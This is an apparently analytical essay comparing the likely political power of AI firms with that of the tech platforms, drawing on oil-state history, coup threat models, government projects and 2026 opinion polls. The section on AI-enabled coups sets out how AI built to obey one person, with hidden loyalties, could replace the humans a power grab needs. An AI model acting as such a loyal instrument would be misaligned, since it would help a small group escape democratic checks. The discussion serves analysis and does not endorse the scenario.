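Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion from the history of oil. Economists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a natural resource rather than from taxing its people's work. Many such countries have served their citizens badly, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine attribute this to incentives, arguing that governments and companies invest in people who can make them money or threaten their hold on power. A government with oil gets its money whether or not anyone builds schools.

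They argue that AI able to replace workers would be like oil in this respect. It would cost huge sums to develop, a few firms and governments would control it, and it would bring in revenue without the help of most of the population. AI laboratories would become "the new rentiers", selling artificial labour to every other business and so collecting a share of almost all economic activity.

Platforms also took a cut of other people's business, as Uber does with each fare, but they needed customers with money to spend. Facebook's advertisers were paying to reach people who earned wages, and Amazon's warehouses are useless without shoppers. Drago and Laine expect that an automated economy could largely do without ordinary consumers, with firms and governments trading land, energy and computing power among themselves. This is the premise with no counterpart in the platform era. It concerns future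 systems; today OpenAI and Anthropic sell mostly to people and businesses that depend on human income.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on all companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, and AI firms paid only part of that. Oil, by comparison, provides about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. The rich democracies are therefore still far from depending on AI for their revenue. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, adds that no company yet earns even 1% of the world's GDP.

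The record of oil states is more mixed than the word "curse" implies, and Drago and Laine report much of the contrary evidence themselves. They cite work by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when it was still above 100 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. Norway shared its oil wealth without the threat of one, but it had built a working democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic avoided the harm.

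Norway seems the closest match for the countries where most AI firms' customers live, since those countries had elections and tax offices long before AI firms existed. Drago and Laine reply that AI would be worse than oil. Oil-rich rulers still need people to drill, govern and fight, and they know the oil may run out. AI could do those jobs too, and would keep improving. It could also help a government spot a revolt early, which would remove the threat that helped Omanis. The reply has some force, but the more AI differs from oil, the less anyone can learn about it from oil states. That leaves an argument about incentives, and Oman and Norway are evidence that incentives alone do not determine what governments do.

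### Why a coup would need fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the most alarming of these arguments in *AI-enabled coups*, published by Forethought in 2025. They argue that seizing power has always required many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep working, and workers have to keep the economy running, so an attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. AI that surpassed human experts at the relevant work could replace these people, and it could be built to obey a single person. If a few executives or officials also had exclusive access to the best systems, a small group could take power even in an established democracy.

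Platform executives have never had a substitute for their employees, who can limit what a company does by resigning, striking or talking to journalists. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of its staff protested. A company whose AI did its employees' jobs would no longer face that limit. This would matter even if nobody attempted a coup, because employees also affect which contracts a firm can accept and how easily it can keep a secret.

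Part of the premise about exclusive access already holds, since only a few organisations, run by a small number of people, develop the most advanced models. The rest of the premise concerns systems that can take over whole institutions. Forethought says governments and companies can substantially reduce the risk of the coup, for example by auditing models for hidden loyalties and by buying military AI from more than one supplier. It lists heads of state and military officials, along with the leaders of AI projects, as the people most likely to attempt a coup. A president with loyal AI soldiers would be more powerful than any company, including the one that made the soldiers.

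### Whether firms or governments would hold the AI labour

All three arguments imply that somebody will gain power and ordinary people will lose it, but none shows that this somebody will be the AI firms. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a scenario in which the first to gain were AI companies, companies in the chip supply chain and the governments that host them. Those groups could easily come into conflict over how to divide what they gained.

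The comparison with oil suggests that governments would have more power than AI firms. In a rentier state, the government collects the rent, and most big oil-producing countries took control of their oil from the foreign companies that had developed it. Saudi Arabia, for instance, had bought out the American owners of Aramco by 1980. If a government came to get most of its revenue from AI, its leaders would have a strong reason to take control of the AI firms too.

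An older precedent suggests that this can take a long time. In ThePrint's *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026), Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, compares AI firms to the British East India Company. The company collected taxes, ran courts and had an army of some 260,000 men, about twice the size of Britain's own. Britain nationalised it after the Indian rebellion of 1857, but by then it had ruled much of India for a century. The comparison exaggerates the power of an AI firm, because the company's army was months away from London by sea, whereas an American AI firm's managers and many of its data centres are within reach of American courts and police.

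Governments therefore seem better placed to end up in formal control, but a firm can have a lot of influence without it. If three AI companies provided half of a government's budget, its finance minister would worry a great deal about their investment plans. That dependence would give the companies structural power on a scale that few firms have ever had. Officials would also need the firms' engineers to keep the systems working, at least until the systems could maintain themselves. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025), an Oxford economist's account of how human-level AI could concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions, treats that outcome as a tail risk, one that is unlikely but very serious. That seems a fair description of the strongest forms of all three arguments.

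### Whether competition would spread the power out

Several firms now build leading models, and a government that dislikes one of them can often buy from another. Experts disagree about whether this will last. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reported in July 2026 on a survey of more than 350 people with knowledge of foreign policy and AI. About 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier models in 2035, while 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Only a tenth of the answers fell near the middle of the scale.

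Mukunda thinks rivalry could make matters worse. In his view, the firms' valuations make sense only if one of them becomes a monopoly, and if none does, they will compete for power with each other as well as with the state. They might then spend more on politics, but rivals who spend against each other also cancel some of each other's influence. For example, a senator opposed by one AI firm may get help from another.

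Competition between AI firms protects against some of these dangers more than others. A coup by a company is much less likely when no firm is far ahead and others have systems good enough to detect or resist an attempt. Competition also weakens any single firm's hold over a government. But it does almost nothing about the intelligence curse. Ten competing firms selling cheap artificial labour would replace workers at least as fast as one expensive monopoly, and the workers would still lose their bargaining power. AI firms as an industry could then become much more powerful relative to citizens, while officials could still easily replace any one of them.

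### Influence that governments can still reverse

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks the narrower question of what could stop governments from restraining AI development if they later decided they had to. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, lists 15 developments that could do so, including the spread of untracked chips, war between the United States and China, and the influence of AI companies. He expects the companies to lobby against restraint because their leaders reached their positions by believing in advanced AI and expect to gain enormously from it. The companies might also use their own models to sway public opinion.

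He classes company influence as one of only four reversible items on the list. This fits the history of the platforms, which lost a good deal of political goodwill in 2018. A new government can refuse to meet lobbyists, limit campaign spending or break up a firm.

The effects of AI firms' influence may last longer than those of the platforms' influence. If Congress passed a general privacy law tomorrow, years late, it would still bring most of the benefit. Barnett rates the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. If lobbying delayed a rule until after such a model existed, the harm would remain even if the firms lost all their influence the following year. Lobbying by Uber or Facebook never carried that risk. Nobody has shown that present models are dangerous in Barnett's sense, so this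 too is an argument about future systems, but the lobbying that could delay such a rule may already be happening.

Barnett also thinks company influence and society's dependence on AI make each other worse, and he rates dependence as difficult to reverse. A government whose hospitals and army ran on one firm's models could still restrict the firm's political spending, but it would find it much harder to switch the models off.

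## The view that AI firms will be weaker than the platforms

A government has more leverage over an AI firm than it had over Google or Uber. The firm needs scarce chips and a lot of electricity, it hopes to sell to hospitals and armies that follow strict rules, and many of its customers can switch to a rival within minutes. The main arguments for expecting weaker firms come from a scholar of international relations, a former OpenAI researcher and three computer scientists. These writers disagree about how powerful AI itself will become.

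### What governments can withhold

Stephen Walt, who teaches international relations at Harvard, answered Bremmer's technopolar thesis in November 2021. Bremmer had written that technology companies exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space, as quoted in The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country*. Walt replied that "the smart money would be on states", according to the extract in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won’t Remake the Global Order* (2021). He argued that states decide when to use force, and their citizens mostly go along. Companies have limited liability and legal personhood because governments granted them. The Chinese manufacturer Huawei suddenly could not get chips because a government had blocked the sales. After a terrorist attack or a financial crisis, people turn to their government rather than to the head of Apple.

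The two men disagreed less than this suggests. Bremmer recalled for GZERO Media that he had sketched three futures, and in one of them states regained control of a fragmented internet.

Most of Walt's points apply to Facebook as much as to OpenAI, so they don't show that AI firms are weaker than platforms. New York had courts and police in 2015 and still gave in to Uber, because platform power affects whether officials want to use the powers they have. Two of Walt's examples may involve powers that work better against AI firms. An AI firm needs advanced chips far more than Facebook did in its early years, so the kind of ban that hurt Huawei would hurt it more. Walt also mentions Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Facebook relied on that protection, but an AI firm may lack it because a chatbot's answers are the company's own product.

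In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) list many such powers, but they also list ways governments strengthen AI firms. Governments can often use the same power to weaken or strengthen a firm.

| What the government controls | How it could restrain a firm | How it could strengthen a firm |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and computing | Restrict access, or require government-run data centres | Give the firm priority |
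| Electricity | Cut off supply, or threaten to | Give the firm priority on the grid |
| Competition law | Break up or fine the firm | Shield it from antitrust cases |
| Trade | Impose export controls and tariffs | Help it sell abroad |
| Safety rules | Require outside evaluations | Leave loopholes |

Singh and Reuel write about state-owned grids, but private utilities supply most American electricity customers, so American officials would usually have to act through regulators and permits.

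Few governments have all these powers, so an AI firm that is weak against the US government could still be strong against almost all others. Singapore, for example, could not cut off an American lab's chips the way the United States could cut off Huawei's. Technology contributed 17.7% of Singapore's GDP in 2024, and Singh and Reuel think that such dependence could let AI firms deter strict oversight just by threatening to leave.

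### A forecast of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the American government to go much further than regulation. In June 2024 he forecast in *IV. The Project*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, that some form of government project would be building the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought it absurd that officials would leave superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to a startup, and compared this to letting Uber improvise the development of atomic bombs.

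In Aschenbrenner's account, officials first become alarmed, perhaps because AI helps a novice make a biological weapon or because Chinese spies are found to have infiltrated the labs. By 2026 or 2027, officials in Washington are asking whether they need another Manhattan Project. The leading labs then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner expected the government's relationship with the labs to resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so the government would not have to own them.

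He gave two reasons why the firms would lose their independence. First, no private company could protect its models from a determined Chinese effort to steal them, so the labs would need the intelligence agencies' help and have to accept their vetting and monitoring. Second, officials would refuse to let a chief executive command what amounted to the country's most powerful weapon.

Some of this has happened. A congressional commission on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024, and the energy secretary spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on AI security (White House, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*). The order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive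 order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). But companies could decline, and officials got no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

In late September the White House announced another order and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that at the announcement the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force, held its first official meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the director of national intelligence chairs it and that a defence undersecretary will build a system for labs to report hacks and other failures. The task force's leaders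 warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports. But the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, and Trump has called the accord only "morally binding".

So security officials have become central to AI policy, as Aschenbrenner predicted, but they mostly make requests, whereas he expected them to give orders. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is an exception. In September, Gibbons could still describe Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as individuals who decide whether to release models that might eventually harm millions of people. Public ownership was still only a demand at the end of October, when the journalist Spencer Ackerman published *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026). Others oppose any move in that direction, including Adam Thierer in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

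The forecast's deadline is 2028, and Aschenbrenner expected the government to act late. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, but the full-scale effort began only in December 1941, after officials had ignored a British report for months. A similarly slow start on AI would be consistent with the forecast, so it is hard to refute before 2028.

Even if the project arrives, the firms might not be politically weak. Boeing can sell stealth fighters only to the government, but members of Congress with Boeing factories in their districts have good reason to fight for its contracts. Boeing also used what it learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner. A firm in that position has less control over its most sensitive products but gains allies who want it to survive. Those allies may change. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold,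 2026) reports that in October 2026 AI executives were warmly welcomed at the White House but were bracing for a Democratic Congress.

### Slow institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think AI's effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but each drug must still go through years of clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that where safety is critical, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

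Their position suggests that AI firms will be weaker than the platforms, although they were not writing about the political power of AI firms. A firm that wants to sell a system for diagnosing cancer needs regulators, hospitals and insurers to agree, and any of them can refuse or set conditions. While it waits for approval, it has no users to call on for political support, whereas Uber did. Most arguments that AI firms will become very powerful also depend on governments being able to manage without their citizens' work, and slow adoption would delay that.

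This works less well for chatbots, because a doctor or lawyer can start using one at work before the hospital or law firm has a policy on it. By the time managers write the policy, much of the staff may object to losing the tool.

Kapoor and colleagues also want to reform slow institutions. They criticise bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. AI firms would benefit from many of the same reforms, so they have a reason to lobby for them. Institutions therefore restrain the firms only as long as the firms fail to change them, and much of the disagreement among forecasters is about how able the firms are to do so.

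### Customers who can switch

Another argument that AI firms will be weaker concerns competition. Facebook and Uber had network effects, meaning that each became more useful to a person as other people used it. People wanted to be on Facebook because their friends were there. On Uber, more riders attracted more drivers, which shortened waits and attracted still more riders.

A newcomer with a better app had to persuade many people to switch at once, so platform markets tended to have one dominant company. The strength of these network effects varied. Uber's drivers could also drive for Lyft, for instance, and Google's position depended as much on its data and its deals with phone makers as on network effects. But if a government restricted a dominant platform, users had few good alternatives, which gave them a reason to side with the platform.

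A chatbot's answers do not improve when more people use it, except when the developer trains its next model on their conversations. Several firms sell models that can do most of the same work, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading models by some months. Aschenbrenner had expected two or three leading developers, with open models a couple of years behind. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. A government would therefore inconvenience users much less by blocking one firm's model than by blocking Facebook.

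Chatbot memory changes this a little by giving users a reason to stay, as R Street predicted. But this switching cost comes from a person's own past use, so it doesn't grow with the number of other users. It is also modest, because people can ask a chatbot to write out what it remembers and paste the text into a rival chatbot.

AI agents, which act for a user by sending email or making purchases, could create real network effects. If shops had to build a separate connection for each agent, they would start with the most popular one, which would then become more useful and attract more users. But many agents can operate an ordinary website, and shared technical standards let one connection serve several agents. An agent could even weaken an older platform's network effects by comparing Uber and Lyft before each ride. For now, memory makes a chatbot more of a nuisance to leave, and agents are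 likely to give a company the position the platforms have only if it can keep its connections exclusive.

Rivalry also divides the industry's political spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The super PAC opposes strict AI rules, while Anthropic has given money to a group that supports candidates who favour them. Platform companies sometimes worked against each other too. When Google threatened in 2021 to withdraw its search engine from Australia over a law on paying for news, Microsoft backed the law and offered its own, Bing, as a replacement. Parliament passed an amended law and Google stayed. Google's threat was less frightening because Australia had an alternative, and a government facing a similar threat from one AI firm would have several alternatives.

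Substitutes protect a government from user backlash much less when its rules cover every firm. New York's proposed cap applied to Lyft as well as Uber, so riders could not escape it by changing apps. A strict limit on all advanced models would similarly give users of every chatbot the same complaint. American firms can also argue against such limits on the grounds that customers could switch to a Chinese open-weight model, which they can download and which no American regulator supervises.

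### What state control would mean for the public

Two of the arguments for weakness conflict. Aschenbrenner's project would merge the leading labs and so end the rivalry that lets a government replace one firm with another. If the merged project became indispensable, officials might have to bargain with the people who ran it.

A firm that cannot refuse its government may still have a lot of power over everyone else. Suppose a tax agency uses an AI firm's model to decide whom to audit. The agency can threaten to cancel the contract, but a taxpayer cannot, and may never learn which model picked them. Secrecy would make this worse. Aschenbrenner expected researchers on the project to accept constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. Google employees could protest publicly against a Pentagon contract in 2018, but people working under those conditions probably could not.

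State control could also concentrate power in very few hands. Alex Pentland of MIT, responding to Walt's column for Boston Global Forum, called the choice between states and technology a false one and said that China could not govern so completely without its technological strength. In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and Gibbons cites polling that shows most Americans are uncomfortable with this. If similar rules applied to superintelligence, one person would have far more power than any platform executive has had.

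Aschenbrenner trusts the government more than the firms because courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained it for centuries. He also wants Congress to have a role and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials. But he thinks, much as Forethought does, that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government without help from employees. If so, a president with the same systems might not need the generals' cooperation either.

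Like the people who expect AI firms to become more powerful than the platforms, Aschenbrenner thinks that advanced AI could let a small group overpower everyone else and that governments and firms will become closely tied. He differs from them mainly over whether governments or firms will be in control. Walt's argument does not depend on AI becoming that powerful, and Kapoor and colleagues reject the idea that superintelligence would overwhelm institutions. If they are right, AI firms could be weaker than the platforms without the public losing power to the state.

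## Whether users will defend AI firms as they defended platforms

Control over chips and permits gives a government little power over AI firms if voters punish the officials who use it. If people defend their chatbots as New Yorkers defended Uber in 2015, AI firms will have platform power too. Chatbots already have the mass use that platform power requires, but polls suggest that people like them much less than they liked Google or Amazon.

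### How popular the platforms were

In 2015, 71% of Americans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country, and 17% thought the effect was negative. By 2019 the figures were 50% and 33%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies’ impact* (2019). Views worsened at about the same rate among Democrats and Republicans.

Pew Research Center's *From Businesses and Banks to Colleges and Churches* (2024) reports 53% positive and 44% negative views in a January 2024 survey of 5,140 adults. It is hard to tell whether this is a slight recovery from 2019, because 18% of people in the 2019 survey volunteered that the effect was mixed or neutral, or gave no opinion, whereas almost everyone in the 2024 online survey chose a side. Pew's two reports also differ on the share of Republicans with a positive view in 2019, which is 44%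 in one and 58% in the other. In the series with the higher 2019 figure, Republican approval fell to 38% by 2021, the year Facebook and Twitter removed Donald Trump, and then partly recovered.

Culpepper and Thelen relied on different evidence. In a 2018 global brand ranking by the polling firm YouGov, which combined opinions on quality, value, reputation and similar measures, Google came first, YouTube second and Amazon sixth. Facebook came fifth, although the Cambridge Analytica scandal had broken only months earlier and 56% of Americans in one poll had named Facebook as the technology company they trusted least. In a 2018 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 74% of respondents worldwide trusted technology businesses to do what is right, and no other industry scored above 62%.

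The platforms did much better with YouGov than with Pew, partly because YouGov asked about brands and Pew asked about the country. Somebody who loves Google Maps can also think that technology companies are bad for America. Platform power depends mainly on people's attachment to products like Maps, so a fair test for AI has to consider how much people think it helps them as well as how they think it affects society.

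### What Americans thought of AI in 2026

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys from 2026, all with randomly recruited samples. Negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in every survey. Two of the five also asked about regulation and jobs, and are reported in *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) and *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026).

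| Pollster and dates in 2026 | Adults surveyed | What people judged | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | Whether AI will do more harm or more good | 55% | 34% |
| Annenberg, 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | AI's impact on the United States over ten years | 39% | 18% |
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | Whether AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% |
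| Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post, 9–13 October | 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% | 42% |

The fifth poll, by Gallup and Bentley University in May, found only 9% with a positive view. Much of the variation comes from the answers the polls offered. Pew and Annenberg included a middle option, which more than a third of people chose, while nearly everyone in the Ipsos poll chose good or bad.

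AI was unpopular before most people had used a chatbot. In 2021, when Pew first asked Americans whether they were more concerned or excited about AI, the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one. By 2026, when the question was worded slightly differently, the ratio was more than five to one. Technology companies, by contrast, were widely liked when the platform era's bad years began, and even in 2019 more Americans viewed them positively than negatively.

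Americans also want more control over AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, taken on 24–28 September, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 58% of Republicans, while 8% thought it had done too much. In early 2018, when Pew asked who should restrict false information online, 56% of Americans said technology companies and 39% said the government. The questions are too different for a direct comparison, but many Americans were evidently willing to let the platforms police themselves, and there is little sign of that attitude towards AI.

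AI did much better in Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) than in other polls. It found 46% of Americans favourable to AI and 45% unfavourable on 1–5 October, compared with 42% and 51% in September. The gap with other polls may be partly due to the word "favourable", which people can use to rate AI as a product as well as its effect on society. When Ipsos asked a few days later whether AI was good or bad for people personally, the answers were also nearly even, at 50% good and 49% bad.

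Much of the improvement in Navigator's figures came from Republicans, whose net rating of AI rose 16 points in a month. President Trump held a friendly summit with technology executives between the two polls, so some Republicans may have been following his lead. The parties were already moving apart in May, when The Washington Times (2026) reported on a survey in which 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year. If this continues, AI firms could have defenders in only one party. Those defenders would be much less useful than Uber's riders were, because a Democratic mayor could ignore Republican fans of AI more safely than de Blasio could ignore commuters.

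### The technology, the firms and their leaders

There is little sign that people who fear AI still trust the companies that make it, the way many nervous flyers trust Boeing or their airline. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five people in Britain had a negative opinion of AI companies. However, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that Britons disliked tobacco and gambling companies far more.

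American evidence is better on leaders than on companies. Ludwig (2026) reported in *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* that only 33% of adults in November 2026 had confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's best interests, a lower share than for any other group Pew asked about. But "technology leaders" includes the heads of the old platforms, and most Americans don't yet know who runs the newer firms.

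Navigator Research asked Americans about four executives by name and found that 65% were unfamiliar with Sam Altman of OpenAI and 83% with Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

| Executive | Favourable | Unfavourable | Favourable share of those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 36% | 56% | 39% |
| Sam Altman | 13% | 22% | 37% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 27% | 53% | 34% |
| Dario Amodei | 6% | 12% | 33% |

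Altman and Amodei have much milder net ratings than Zuckerberg, but only because so few people have heard of them. Among people with an opinion, all three are rated about equally badly. People who recognise Amodei probably follow the news more closely than most, so the wider public could judge him differently. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic would be optimistic to expect that a better-known chief executive would make them more popular.

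### Why people use AI and still dislike it

According to Navigator Research, 56% of Americans use AI at least weekly, up seven points since December 2025. Uber would have seen a user base like that as political support it could mobilize.

This is partly because the people who dislike AI are often not the people who use it most. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of those who had used it many times or almost every day. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for age, party, education and several other characteristics. Hearing a lot about AI made no such difference once they controlled for use.

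The survey can't show that using AI makes people like it, because people who like AI are also more willing to use it. Two other facts count against the idea. AI use has grown enormously since 2021, while Pew's figures on attitudes to AI have become much worse. Young adults have led in adopting AI, according to AP-NORC, yet 65% of Americans under 30 told Ipsos that it was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

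Another explanation is that a tool can help each person who uses it while its spread makes them all worse off. A junior lawyer may use a chatbot to finish contracts faster and also expect her firm to hire fewer junior lawyers soon. Giving it up would make her slower than her colleagues without preventing the hiring cuts. Her use of AI is therefore weak evidence of how she would vote on it. She depends on the chatbot roughly as Americans once depended on U.S. Steel, without affection for the company that makes it.

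The third explanation, and perhaps the most damaging for the firms, is that many people don't think AI has done much for them. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) asked 2,177 American adults in February and March how various technologies had affected their own lives. Of these, 72% chose a positive answer for the internet and 65% for smartphones, but only 30% did for AI, slightly fewer than the 35% for social media. About a quarter thought AI had made their lives worse, and over a third thought it had made no difference.

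Culpepper and Thelen's account suggests that people will value AI as consumers and worry about it as citizens. The Ipsos poll partly fits this, since 50% thought AI was good for them and 42% thought it was good for society. But the gap is small, and half the country sees no personal benefit to weigh against its worries. Fewer people seem to find chatbots liberating than once felt that way about Uber or Amazon.

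This could change, since chatbots are only a few years old and people may grow more attached to agents that do errands than to a program that drafts emails. Platform power also doesn't require a majority. About a third of Americans in the Annenberg survey used AI many times or almost every day, and legislators would be afraid to oppose a third of the electorate if those voters cared enough about keeping the service.

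### Jobs, children and talk of catastrophe

AI firms never had quite as much goodwill as the platforms. Culpepper and Thelen identify two conditions for platforms to lose goodwill: a direct conflict with users, and events that make people think as citizens. The same conditions help to explain why AI firms have had trouble building goodwill.

Fear for jobs meets both conditions. In the Ipsos poll, 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, including majorities of both parties and every income group. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that protecting workers should be a very or extremely important priority for the government. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an interview with Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who imagined self-driving trucks running on his local interstate day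 and night. He worried that he and others would lose their jobs.

Amazon's customers could ignore conditions in its warehouses because other people worked there. Uber threatened the jobs of taxi drivers, but they were a small share of any city's voters, and many riders were happy to see them replaced. AI might threaten the jobs of its own customers. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reported in August 2026 that nearly half of the young people in one survey expected AI to harm their careers. New graduates who blame AI for a failed job search are unlikely to email their senators in support of AI firms.

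Most of this is still fear of what may happen. The firms' position could improve a lot if AI raises wages or creates new kinds of work, but public opinion may become much more hostile than the 2026 polls show if large numbers of people lose their jobs.

Children's safety also sets users against the companies, because many parents use the same products as their children. In the Annenberg survey, respondents who expected AI to harm children's safety online led those who expected it to help by 50 points, compared with 46 points for jobs. Only privacy had a larger negative margin, at 63 points, and only medical research had a positive one. The platforms faced similar complaints about social media and children, so parents and legislators already know the argument well.

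Talk of catastrophe has no equivalent in the platform era. Facebook's leaders apologised for leaks and false news, but they didn't warn customers that future versions of Facebook could cause human extinction. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The 38% who were very concerned are probably the better measure, because "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give. That share is close to the 33% who told Ipsos there was a high risk of human extinction.

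Politicians of both parties would like AI firms' leaders to stop predicting both prosperity and doom. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that lawmakers were bewildered to hear both, sometimes in a single public appearance. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Amodei to complain of his "panic-inducing commentary". Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, saw an opportunity and wanted his party to campaign on the industry's political money, data centres, and the protection of workers and children.

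It is less clear that the warnings have cost the firms support. Leaders of the main labs called for a slowdown on 12 September, and Navigator's rating of AI had risen by early October. The warnings also put the firms on the same side as the 64% of Americans who think AI is developing too fast, though the two may disagree about what slowing down means. But it is strange for a company to seek popularity that rests on customers' fear of its product. Voters who take the warnings seriously might reasonably conclude that someone other than the company should be in charge.

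### Loyalty to a model

Some people love their chatbots. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model whose manner was warm and flattering, with GPT-5. Many users protested online, and some described it as losing a friend. Within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. It removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite further protests.

The protesters were a small minority of ChatGPT's users, but they had the attachment that platform power requires. However, they were attached to a particular model and angry with the company that made it, whereas Uber's riders in New York were angry with the mayor. OpenAI could hardly have asked GPT-4o's defenders to lobby for it while they were accusing it of taking away something they loved.

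The political effect of users' attachment to a chatbot would depend on who takes it away. If a state banned companion chatbots and OpenAI had to switch off a model that thousands of residents talked to every evening, many of them would probably write to their legislators, and the company could make that easier with a button like Uber's. Their loyalty to the model would then help the firm, whatever they thought of the firm itself.

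Most of the AI rules under discussion in 2026 would not make services less convenient for users. A company can let outside experts test a model, or report an accident to the government, without its customers noticing. Culpepper and Thelen acknowledged that users have no particular reason to oppose a regulation that leaves a service just as convenient. Uber could show riders longer waits in its app, but an AI firm would struggle to show the cost of a safety audit to someone who wants help with a cover letter. A rule that delayed new models would be nearly as hard to campaign against, because few users would miss a model they had never tried.

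The firms' public efforts have so far been more basic than Uber's. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company was talking to people around the country about the benefits of AI. Curi judged that such efforts had failed to win people over. A company normally needs public support before it can ask people for help against a regulator.

### Whether the hostility is deep enough to matter

*Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (Saad, 2026) reported that Americans' average confidence in national institutions had been below 30% for five years running. The Mercatus Center's *Amidst "Techlash," Many Americans Still View Technology Industry in a Positive Light* also placed the platforms' decline in 2019 within a wider loss of trust. Churches, colleges and the media had lost support too, and technology companies still ranked second among the institutions in Pew's poll. AI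 firms can't point to a similar ranking, since technology leaders came last among the groups in Pew's November 2026 survey. General distrust may explain why ratings are low, but it doesn't explain why technology leaders were rated below every other group.

A better objection is that the platforms survived years of bad polls. In 2018, 55% of Americans already thought that technology companies had too much power and influence. The share who thought social media companies had too much power and influence in politics rose from 72% in 2020 to 78% in February 2024, according to Benton Institute's *Americans’ Views of Technology Companies* (2024). Congress still passed no general privacy law. In November 2020, California's voters approved a ballot measure that let Uber and Lyft keep treating their drivers as contractors. Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers’ rights in California* called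 user loyalty Uber's secret political weapon in that fight.

People may also tell pollsters one thing and do another. Culpepper and Thelen cite research on the "privacy paradox", which found that consumers who say they value privacy will give it up for a slightly lower price. Culpepper and Thelen still expected a platform that lost a great deal of public confidence to suffer regulatory losses, even if its market share and share price held up. Facebook's history since 2018 gives that prediction mixed support, because the company lost regulatory fights in California but mostly avoided losing them in Congress.

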